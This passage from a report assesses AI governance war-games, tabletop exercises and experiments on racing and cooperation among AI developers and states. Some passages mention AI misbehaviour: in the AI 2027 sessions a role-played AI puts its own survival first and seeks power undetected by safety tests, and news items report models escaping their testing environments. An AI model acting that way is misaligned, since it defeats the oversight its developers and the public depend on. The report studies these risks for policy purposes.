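| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players either worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players are well informed, but they include few of the people whose cooperation is at issue. Only four groups came from AI companies, and three of them played before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The study does not report whether any of these players influenced their company's strategy.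 Governments are not one of the study's categories, and no game took place in China.

### Agreements and defections

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI development or to pursue it jointly. The facilitators say defections were common in those games. When they used the secret check, at least one team with substantial AI resources usually defected.

This is the study's most discouraging result for anyone who hopes that rivals will keep their word, but it is weaker evidence about individual players than it seems. If each of four parties independently had an 80 per cent chance of complying, at least one would still defect 59 per cent of the time, so treaties can usually fail even when most signatories are honest. The lack of counts also makes the failure rate uncertain. If, for illustration, parties defected from three of five agreements, the true rate could be anywhere from about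 15 to 95 per cent by the usual statistical standard.

The check may also encourage defection. A facilitator who asks each party in private whether it wants to cheat raises an option that some players would not have considered, and makes it sound like a normal move. The question is realistic, since real governments and companies do consider cheating. But a defection in reply to a direct question is weaker evidence than a plan to cheat that players devised unprompted.

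Such plans did occur. The facilitators report that in most games, most actors took underhand actions in private while criticising other teams' ethics in public. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the most capable AI before all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. The rules again make deception easy, because every team may keep one of its two actions secret in every round. Audits of AI laboratories would have made deception harder, but players rarely gave them priority. An audit uses one of a team's few actions and adds nothing to its scores, so it is hard to know whether the players undervalued audits or just responded to the rules.

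The scarcity of agreements is more striking because most players knew about AI risk and many had chosen to work on it, which might be expected to make cooperation more common. However, players were supposed to act as the real leaders would, so someone personally cautious could still play a technology executive as reckless. The facilitators found that players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. Comparing the four groups from AI companies with the rest would help show whether this reflects how the companies behave or how their critics see them, but the study does not include this comparison.

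Some agreements also failed for reasons unrelated to the parties' intentions. Every second turn, the facilitator rolls dice to decide an American presidential election, taking account of circumstances such as unemployment. The study reports that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. This may reflect a real difficulty in making long-term commitments with a democracy. The disruption also depends on how players imagine the new president, and the facilitators observed that even American players were not good at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

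### Late bargains and early trust

Many races ended in negotiations between the United States and China as one side neared transformative AI. The teams usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. When they did reach a makeshift agreement, defections often followed, and some games ended with cyber attacks or military conflict in the last few minutes.

The game compresses time severely, although real crises also create time pressure. Thirty minutes of play represent two years, so ten minutes of bargaining represent eight months, which a real government could use to draft, consult lawyers and test a monitoring system. The ending is a separate problem, because the threat of future racing, which sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, has no force on the final turn. Agreements made late in the game could fail for this reason alone, even if they would hold between states that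 expected to deal with each other for decades.

According to the facilitators, prospects were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then agreed on a treaty with rigorous verification. In earlier games, Avin and colleagues had similarly found agreements easier to reach when cooperation started early, when players recognised a common threat, or when they were already inclined to help others.

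That last condition complicates the advice, because cooperative players will probably both start talking early and keep their promises, so early talks could accompany good results without causing them. The value of verification is partly built into the rules, since the facilitator tells teams that cheating is harder when they have invested in verification. The Singapore Agreement is at least consistent with the facilitators' view that trust-building alone is not enough. Its parties negotiated for years, but the text was still weak, and the agreement collapsed when one party found a strong reason to break it.

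Even a treaty that everyone obeyed did not guarantee a good ending. The facilitators typically still rolled dice to decide whether the final system was safe, because they believe that cooperation would improve the odds of solving the technical problem but could not ensure a solution.

### Why no team delayed

In almost all of the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the choice to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of these players knew the risks well, and some had spent the game lecturing others about them in their roles as company leaders.

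The victory conditions can explain this finding. It runs against what one would expect from such a crowd, so a risk-averse group of players cannot be the reason. A team on the last turn might give its system a 60 per cent chance of being safe. It then has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it deploys, and no chance of winning through technology if it waits. A player who cares only about winning should deploy at any odds above zero. A player who thinks a universal disaster is as bad as victory is good should still deploy at 60 per cent, and would hold back only below 50 per cent.

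Rivals make waiting even less attractive. If another team is likely to deploy in the same round, a team that waits gives up its chance to win and is still exposed to the other team's mistake. Deploying would add a second risk, but everyone would share that risk while only the team could gain the prize. The theory of races describes this incentive, and the game reproduces it well. But the game cannot show how strong the incentive is for a real company, which would still have customers, staff and products the year after a delay.

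Players were more willing to stop at an earlier stage. The facilitators list a pause before AGI or comprehensive AI services among the actions that frequently led to better outcomes, although they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". A team that pauses in the middle of the game still has time to win, so it gives up less than a team that pauses at the end. In the Singapore Agreement game, the Chinese team spent years on safety checks after defeating its rivals. These cases suggest that players' willingness to wait depended more on what they would lose by waiting than on how well they understood the danger.

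In almost every game, at least one actor advocated for AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through. The facilitators say that this often helped steer the game towards safer deployment, but that the advocacy might have come from a player's personal convictions or from a team's cynical pursuit of soft power.

### Rivalry between states

In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI first. These attacks left the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI than they were before running the games. They think agreements that guarantee each state's independence are critical when only one transformative AI system is likely to dominate.

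The concern is reasonable, since a government might well see a rival's sudden and permanent supremacy as a threat to its existence. But second place earns nothing in the game, the scores give teams weapons, and the facilitator decides how the world reacts. In the Singapore Agreement game, the facilitator commented on world opinion before the military strike. When facilitators cite attacks they have adjudicated as a reason to fear war, they are relying partly on their own judgement.

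The record also suggests that cooperation usually came about when a government took over a company or formed a partnership with it. Chinese teams did this more easily, and the facilitators credit them with more success in coordinating safety at home. Some of that advantage is built into the game. An American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or legal challenges, while a Chinese team does not.

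Other parts of the pattern came from the players. Those representing the Chinese government and its company often sat at the same table and planned together without being told to. Players also portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Most of them came from Europe and North America, so this reflects what educated Westerners expect of Chinese leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that many players were much more comfortable in Western roles, and they call for games in other parts of the world, with other designers and facilitators.

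### What players took away

The facilitators believe that the game can greatly change what people think about AI. They describe players who came to accept that AI might transform society within years, paid more attention to cybersecurity and computing power, and understood why a rival government or company behaved as it did. Some learned that their good intentions achieved little when other teams had different aims.

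The study presents these as impressions from conversations during and just after play, and the team planned separate surveys and interviews to measure the effects properly. The study does not follow players after the session, so it cannot show whether any of them later proposed or kept a real agreement.

### Later versions

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a set of prepared policies that reflects the growing research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Facilitators had repeatedly complained that government teams struggled to invent effective rules and reacted to older problems, such as disinformation, while companies raced towards transformative AI. The policy tree might help those teams act sooner, but it might also lead them to choose whatever the designers had listed. The 2025 study excludes every game that used the policy tree, so its results do not describe this version.

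The roles have also changed. By March 2025, when Axios interviewed Gruetzemacher, they included newer developers, and organisers could add another company if enough people came. This addresses a limitation the study acknowledges, which is that its games focused on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft while smaller companies were producing many of the best systems. A former player's unofficial adaptation, *agi development role playing game*, also adds a team of AI safety researchers. The official designers had tried additional actors in their early free-form games, and found that those who could neither build advanced AI nor directly regulate it had little effect on the outcome.

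A full session still takes four to five hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time looking for a shorter format without success, although an abridged game of about three hours exists. He also wanted to run the game for officials in Washington, particularly in the Trump administration, hoping to convince them that developers need some form of coordination. Players of this kind are largely missing from the 43 games.

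## Exercises with officials, experts and companies, and what came of them

Several organisers have run other AI exercises for senior officials, and a few have included staff from leading developers alongside them. Most of these exercises ended with a list of recommendations. Two of them contributed to a guide that a US agency then published for AI companies, the clearest case of an AI exercise contributing to something beyond the exercise itself.

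### CISA's exercises and the playbook

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, to work through an invented cyberattack on a system that uses AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American power grids, hospitals and other essential services from hackers, organised the event. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents.

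Participants represented their own organisations. Officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense took part alongside staff from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and several smaller firms that sell protection for AI systems. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies took part and that the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. CISA's list of participants includes neither Google nor Anthropic, though it ends with "other leading technology firms". OpenAI is the only company on the list whose main business was building frontier AI systems, so the exercise was not really a meeting of the main rivals.

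The group discussed what counts as an AI security incident, what information companies and agencies need from each other when one happens, and how they should work together. Clayton Romans, the CISA official who heads the industry partnership that ran the exercise, told CyberScoop that part of the aim was to agree on a vocabulary with companies new to the field. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), he also said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company, and the companies whom to contact in government. These gains are small but specific, and a four-hour discussion could plausibly produce them.

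Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to developers, hosted a second exercise later that year, which included operators of essential services who were starting to use AI. According to CISA's page on its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants tested a draft "playbook", a guide to who should share what information with whom during an AI security incident. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that about 150 specialists from the two exercises had shaped it.

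CISA was already working on the playbook when it announced the first exercise, and expected to publish it by the end of 2024, so the exercises did not prompt the decision to write it. They came later, when the drafters needed to know what the document should cover and whether the people who would use it could follow it. CISA says the scenarios "helped refine" the text but does not point to any passage that changed as a result, so the size of the contribution is hard to judge. Still, testing a draft on its future users is a sensible way to find steps that look clear on paper but confuse people under pressure.

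The playbook also commits companies to very little. CISA describes it as guidance on how they can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and on what CISA may do with that information. A company that doesn't report a break-in breaks no promise, and the companies promise each other nothing. The playbook is therefore a poor example of a shared commitment, even if unenforceable commitments count.

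Companies that took part praised the exercises. OpenAI's head of security called security "a team sport", and the chief executive of HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, called simulated attacks an invaluable training ground. Such statements in a government press release are weak evidence of the exercises' value, since a firm that sells AI security benefits from being associated with the other participants.

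The subject of the exercises also made cooperation easier than it would be in a race. A developer that reports an attack may embarrass itself, but it keeps its researchers, its customers and its lead, and the attacker also threatens its rivals. In Askell and her co-authors' terms, its exposure is low. A developer that delays a release while others carry on, however, could lose its place in the market. CISA's exercises therefore show that competitors will plan together how to share information about a common enemy. CISA did not ask whether the same people would plan to slow down together, which is a much harder question.

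### Telling cause from sequence

CISA's account shows who attended, what they discussed and which document came afterwards. It also suggests a believable link between the exercise and the document, because a person who has met the right contact at another organisation can reach them faster in an emergency. But it doesn't compare the exercise with alternatives. CISA might have received most of the same comments by emailing the draft to the same 150 people or holding an ordinary meeting.

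It is also hard to tell how much an exercise changes behaviour, because the companies that choose to practise sharing information are probably the ones that were already willing to share it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 12 of the 15 companies at the first exercise later reported an incident voluntarily, but 11 of them would have done so anyway. The reporting rate would be 80 per cent, but the exercise would have changed the behaviour of only one company.

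Case reports can provide better evidence than this when they contain the right details. If a clause appears in the final text but not in the draft, and notes from the session record who proposed it and why, the clause very probably came from the exercise. If an official cites the exercise when explaining a decision, that is useful but weaker evidence, because people like to credit events they enjoyed. The mere fact that a policy followed an exercise is almost worthless as evidence that the exercise caused it. Governments and companies announce AI policies so often that almost any exercise will come shortly before one.

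Confidentiality makes such details scarce. According to Axios, CISA followed standard practice in withholding the scenario of its first exercise, though it later published the scenario online. Other organisers use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule lets officials and company researchers speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from tracing how an idea someone raised in a session shaped that person's later decisions.

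Organisers write most of the reports on these exercises, and they have more reason to write up an exercise that had a lasting effect than one that didn't. Published cases therefore probably make exercises look more effective than they usually are.

In both Susskind's example from the Environmental Protection Agency and the CISA case, what the players learned could be used in work that was already planned. The parties who played Dirty Stuff had agreed to draft a regulation together, and CISA had decided to publish a playbook. Two cases from sources sympathetic to such exercises cannot prove that having work planned beforehand matters, but it would explain why many other exercises have had so little visible effect.

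### Officials rehearsing a crisis

RAND has run more AI exercises for officials and experts than CISA has, but nearly all of them test how a government would respond to a shock, with little or no bargaining between competitors.

Three exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that 15 to 20 senior officials in each session played members of a national Cabinet. In the first of two turns, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, the officials learn of an equally capable rival model with few safeguards that anyone can download. The Cabinet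 can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but not on people who run the other model on their own machines.

The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis. They knew that acting against FlowGPT's developer would mean admitting that the state had backed the wrong project. They also depended on that developer for information about how dangerous its model was. They turned to other countries for help, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Their recommendations included agreeing in advance on what counts as a crisis, building an independent ability to test AI models, and setting up international arrangements that governments can activate quickly.

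The point about slow negotiations matches the results of Intelligence Rising, in which late bargains between states usually failed. It carries some extra weight because the players were senior officials, some of whom might have to handle such a crisis. But the designers wrote much of the difficulty into the scenario. They gave the Cabinet no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT, and the players then asked for one, so the exercise is not independent evidence for that recommendation, though it may well be right. The officials' argument over whether the attacks amounted to a crisis seems more informative, since they could have skipped it and moved straight to a response.

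RAND published these findings in July 2026, so governments have had little time to act on them. The officials also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. No adversary took part, so the discussion did not test whether one would accept the intelligence or misuse it.

The American exercises in RAND's Day After series have a similar design. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advise the US President and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players first hear from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company claims to have reached it and wants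 government support.

The players disagreed about what to do, depending on how they saw the danger. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China. This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which whether a state races depends on the harm it expects from losing control of AI. But it also suggests that players drew on beliefs they already held. Evidence that the exercise had changed many players' minds about the danger would be a more important finding, but it would require surveying them before and after play.

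An exercise about a race can also give people ideas for racing. Players in Two Moonshots often proposed investing more capital in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations. They also identified ways to give developers access to sensitive or even classified government data. Those who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures. The scenario encourages this because it opens with a rival's crash programme and a 12-month deadline. Everyone played on the American side, so players who favoured an understanding with China had nobody to negotiate with and could not test the idea against Chinese demands.

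RAND then ran 26 more games between June 2025 and February 2026 on Infinite Potential, its platform for such exercises. The games used five other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, European Energy and Remote Control. In each, AI has advanced faster than anyone's ability to govern it, and players must propose immediate and longer-term responses. RAND listed the capabilities and plans that players thought they would need if economic stability, public trust and technical control all came under threat. A government could use this list to prepare for emergencies, but it covers one side's needs and gives little evidence of what competing sides would promise each other.

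Another RAND game, Tsunami, deals with relations between states and explores how national leaders might handle artificial general intelligence amid economic, military and cultural pressures. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) draws lessons about how nations might behave and how to build such games. Tsunami is therefore an aid to research and forecasting, and RAND does not present it as a way to bring real governments to an agreement.

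### Two attempts at a pause

The AI Futures Project's exercise again brings rivals together in one room, and adds a player who represents the AI. The organisation is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and become superhuman by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* lists wargames among the things that informed it, so play had a documented effect outside the room, although that effect was on a forecast. The scenario now sets the pace of later games, so a new session that unfolds much as *AI 2027* does adds little independent support for it.

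In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes a session he took part in. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. Two played the US President and his chief of staff, and one man represented everybody who works on AI safety. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the play. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months of game time.

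Adler played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, because the organisers believe nobody yet knows how to control what values an AI has. The roll gave him a system that was not evil but would choose its own survival over humanity's good if it could not have both. He says in his title that the session changed his thinking. He was already worried about AI, so the change may have concerned the details of how a disaster could happen. Someone who had thought the risk absurd would be a stronger test of whether the exercise changes minds.

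Two other sessions of the exercise bear more directly on cooperation. In Plan A, the organisers made the US government more competent and more worried about AI than they expect it to be in reality. That government led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and humanity won easily. In Optimal China, the organisers gave the same competence and worry to the Chinese government, which also refused to accept American dominance. Most of the other players acted as they expected the real companies and governments to act, and the AIs won easily.

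A player who took part in both sessions attributed the difference to what each side could expect without a deal. In Plan A, the United States would probably have won the race if talks had failed, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China was therefore glad to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, the government that wanted a pause was behind. Even if it put all its resources into catching up in computing power, it had nothing to offer an American leadership that didn't take the danger seriously.

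The result fits poorly with the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a state that is well ahead has more reason to pause than the one behind it. In the model, both states agree about how bad a loss of control would be, but the organisers of Optimal China gave the two governments very different views of it. An American leader who thinks the danger is small has no reason to stop. If real governments would act this way, organisers who want to encourage a pause should care most about who plays from the leading country and the leading companies, because persuading those who are behind would achieve much less.

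One session of each kind is weak evidence for these conclusions. The organisers decided in advance which government would be cautious, so Plan A shows what a willing leader might achieve but not how to make a leader willing. The AI's goals also came from a random draw, and in Optimal China it sought power within some ethical limits. The companies did not catch this because their safety tests mainly covered crude misbehaviour. A luckier draw might have saved the same players. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have done better by pressing harder for a deal from the start. But play began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy.

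### Company staff at the table

Google DeepMind has helped to design a role-play game about how AI may affect science and society. In the essay *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and two colleagues, including Shahar Avin, explain why the company wanted one. They think policy papers and round tables are often too slow or vague for such a fast-moving technology, and that written forecasts do not force people to deal with the messiness of human decisions. The game builds on the example of Intelligence Rising.

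Brammer and colleagues chose science as the game's subject partly because progress there depends on policymakers, funders, university researchers and company laboratories, whose incentives and timetables often clash. But these groups are not racing each other to build the most powerful AI. The game is evidence that Google DeepMind, a leading developer, thinks role-play is worth its staff's time. It would be stronger evidence for cooperation among competing developers if Google DeepMind had designed it with OpenAI or Anthropic and sent its own managers to play against theirs.

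Staff from several frontier developers attended a workshop on jobs and the economy in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, and the Windfall Trust, which works on the economic effects of AI, invited 46 people. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that roughly a third came from industry, or about 15 people. Most of the others represented trade unions or civil society groups.

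The participants spoke as themselves and considered two versions of the year 2030. In the "Slow" version, AI disrupts work gradually, through shorter hours and less stable earnings. In the "Fast" version, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Small groups revised a starter list of policies and then voted on which looked most promising. The discussions about the United States produced support for taxing the wealth that AI creates, extending collective bargaining and expanding public services that do not depend on having a job. Participants could not agree on which tax, and many doubted that any of the proposals would be enough in the "Fast" version.

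The workshop produced a ranking of policies, which the organisers call a snapshot of where support was building. They planned to develop it into two reports over the following months. Nobody from a developer promised to do anything. A vote for taxes also commits the voter to little, since the taxes would fall on the whole industry and only Congress could pass them.

In the discussions about the rest of the world, participants objected most strongly to a proposal to pause AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) already in use so that people could review their effects. The objectors preferred to deal with the risks before release, through design and regulation. The proposal was narrower than a pause in development, but the objections suggest that people who want to protect workers from AI do not necessarily support halting it.

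*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a crisis simulation on AI and conflict, held in April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The event was smaller but drew a similar mix of people from government, industry and universities. Such simulations are cheap to add to a conference, but conference guests rarely come to make decisions together, and they go their separate ways afterwards.

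### Companies planning alone

In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately working through what would happen after an AI disaster. According to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, the most likely disaster in these scenarios is a large cyberattack that disrupts banking, the internet, electricity or water. The cause might be AI agents that escape from a test, or criminals who misuse a public model. Several insiders told Axios they expected a major incident within 6 to 12 months.

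OpenAI confirmed part of the story. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, a spokesperson said that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Much of the planning concerns politics. The companies expect public anger and hasty laws after a disaster, and Digital Trends says they want to brief Congress before those laws take shape. This is ordinary prudence for a business, and better-informed legislators could be good for everyone. The plan also aims to protect the industry's interests after a disaster, which is different from trying to make one less likely.

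Planning alone could still change how a company sees the race. Executives who imagine a rival's accident in detail may realise that customers and politicians would punish the whole industry for it, which makes racing look less attractive. But a private exercise at OpenAI would give Anthropic no more reason to trust OpenAI, because Anthropic would not know that the executives' views had changed. Both companies could privately decide to slow down if the other did, and still keep racing because neither knew what the other had decided.

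Planning privately can also make companies less cooperative. A company might rehearse how to shift blame to a competitor, or how to win over a struggling competitor's customers. If the competitor took part, the same exercise could cover who warns whom and which systems each company would switch off. CISA's exercises, which the government hosted, partly did this for cyberattacks.

### How the commitments of 2026 came about

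In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked governments to restrain every company at once but made no commitments to each other. This is a reasonable request from people who think that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

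Many of their leaders took the same view. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers call on governments, rivals and outside bodies to impose limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Organisers of role-plays hope to produce this state of mind. But Pachocki helps to build the systems, and he may have learned more about the stakes from his daily work than he could from an afternoon of role-play.

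A letter in August came closer to the subject of CISA's exercises. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies jointly warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, and called for "collective action". A growing threat to all of them is a simpler explanation for the letter than CISA's exercises. A connection is conceivable, since OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft had taken part in the first exercise, but Anthropic is not on CISA's list of participants, and most of the other signatories cannot have been there, because only 15 companies were.

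The commitment most like a bargain between rivals came in September, when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, as the news agency ANI reported that month. Fudenberg and Koh propose the same measure as a way for firms to find out sooner when a rival speeds up. Anthropic made its commitment first, publicly and without waiting for a promise in return. This approach doesn't require rivals to trust each other, as long as the first step is small enough for one company to take alone. Letting in evaluators means giving up some privacy and time. Stopping development would be a far greater sacrifice, and Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that slowing American companies could give China an advantage.

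At the end of September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* calls it a promise to "self-police", which the government preferred to regulation. The article also says that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) agree that a slowdown is needed, but that it is unclear what they have done to bring one about.

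It is unclear whether an exercise contributed to any of these steps. Journalists and company leaders mostly cite real events as the reasons. Axios attributes the petition's momentum to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI capabilities, and Tom's Hardware points to OpenAI models that escaped from their testing environments. Real incidents are harder to dismiss than invented ones, because nobody can attribute them to the facilitator's choices.

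Some of the people involved have surely played these games. Four groups from AI companies took part in the 43 documented games of Intelligence Rising, and OpenAI sent staff to CISA's first exercise and runs exercises of its own. This overlap is weak evidence that the exercises led to promises, because worry about AI could lead a company both to rehearse disasters and to make promises. Close dates can also mislead. The Partnership on AI workshop, which people from frontier developers attended, opened on 29 July, the day before Axios reported on the petition. The workshop cannot have led 1,200 people to sign, because it had 46 participants, was about jobs and taxes, and had barely begun.

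Interviewing the people who drafted the petition and the evaluator pledges could settle part of the question, since they know where their ideas came from. Some may remember a game in which a promise failed because nobody could check it. If several independently named the same session and idea, that would be better evidence than any of the AI exercises has produced so far.

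## Controlled experiments on racing, talking and pledging

Interviews might reveal where a promise came from, but researchers need a comparison to learn what would have happened without the exercise. In a controlled experiment, they change one thing, such as whether players can talk, and see how the results differ. Researchers have tested several parts of an AI role-play this way: the race, conversation between rivals, pledges, and the acting itself. Most of the players were students or paid online workers, who may be poor stand-ins for developers.

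### An AI race between strangers

The experiment closest to this report's subject dates from July 2026. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the model of voluntary safety commitments, describe it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company racing the other player's.

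In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so players could not plan a betrayal for a known final round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

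Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. A player who rushed against a careful rival got 2.4 units and left the rival 0.6, while two careful players got 1 each and two who rushed got 2 each. But at the end, a winner who had rushed could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version. A winner who had rushed in half the rounds of the 60 per cent version therefore had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

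Over a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would expect to earn £1.18 each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect £1.22 each in the 10 per cent version, 54p in the 60 per cent version and 14p in the 90 per cent version. In the 60 and 90 per cent versions, players who never change course face something like an assurance game. Pairs in these two versions still chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the 10 per cent version.

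Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict rushing. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent version later and then looked for other patterns. A search for patterns in data will turn up some by chance, so the findings that follow are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

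The strongest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival's last move was Unsafe. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. In one of its fuller versions, the odds of choosing Unsafe rather than Safe are about 1.9 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one (a coefficient of 0.640). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 65 per cent of the time after an Unsafe move. This ratio holds only for a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position relative to the rival was average for the sample.

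The size of the effect depends on the method. In the analysis the researchers registered in advance, the ratio is only about 1.3, and if there were no effect, a ratio at least that far from 1 would turn up by chance about 6 times in 100. That analysis accounts for some pairs being generally more prone to rush than others, so part of the larger figure may reflect hasty pairs rather than players reacting to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either figure as the causal effect of one move on the next.

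The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients have the opposite sign, with a bigger lead associated with more rushing.

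The instructions describe no way for players to talk or send messages. Players saw each other's moves, earnings, risk and position, but never learned who the other person was. The experiment therefore did not test whether talking, let alone role-playing, would have slowed the race. But if players do copy a rival's haste, a developer that visibly takes the first step towards caution might find that its rival copies that too.

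These players can stand in for developers only in their tendency to match a stranger's risk-taking. They did this with little to gain, and a company with billions at stake has more reason to. They are a poor guide to how much danger would make a company stop. The bonus for the whole study was at most £5, and someone who ignores the difference between a 60 and a 90 per cent chance of losing a couple of pounds may care about it when a company's survival is at stake.

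The game also misrepresented the danger, because a setback hurt only the winner. Against a reckless rival in the 90 per cent version, a player therefore did best by staying just behind. Being second would not protect a developer from a disaster that harmed everyone.

### What conversation adds

Since the late 1950s, researchers have used social dilemmas to compare groups that can talk with groups that cannot. In a social dilemma, each person gains by being selfish, but everyone does worse if all are selfish than if all cooperate. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 35 years of these experiments found that communication significantly increased cooperation.

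*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect by the standards of psychology. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that talked cooperated more than about 84 per cent of the people in groups that did not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion (about 89 per cent) and 0.46 for written messages (about 68 per cent). It was stronger in larger groups, and did not differ significantly between talking before a repeated game and talking during it.

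A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, used six decades of research with nearly 230,000 participants to test how nine features of a dilemma affect cooperation. Communication and sanctions (rewards or punishments for what people do) raised cooperation the most. People also cooperated more when their interests conflicted less. These findings agree with the race models, in which penalties and a smaller prize for rushing both make it easier to be careful.

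These results are the strongest experimental support for bringing rivals together. They also favour meeting in person over typing messages, which matters for games that moved online. But they show the benefit of talking, which rivals can do without a role-play. If two executives would talk just as frankly over dinner, a role-play adds nothing to the effect that Balliet measured. To add value, it would have to get people talking who otherwise would not, or give them something better to talk about.

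*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tests three explanations for why conversation increases cooperation. People who talk may feel closer to each other. They may get a sense of whether the other person is likely to cooperate, and act on it. They may make promises that they would feel bad about breaking. Face-to-face communication increased cooperation by 56 percentage points, and the paper attributes about 74 per cent of the increase, or roughly 41 points, to people's ability to judge whether their partner was likely to cooperate.

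That finding is a problem for role-play, because players in character hide some of the evidence. A player may be more reliable in life than the ruthless, treaty-breaking executive they play, or less reliable than the kindly president. The debrief, when players speak as themselves again, could be a better time to judge them than the game. Organisers who want rivals to get to know each other therefore have a reason to avoid cutting the debrief short when a session runs late.

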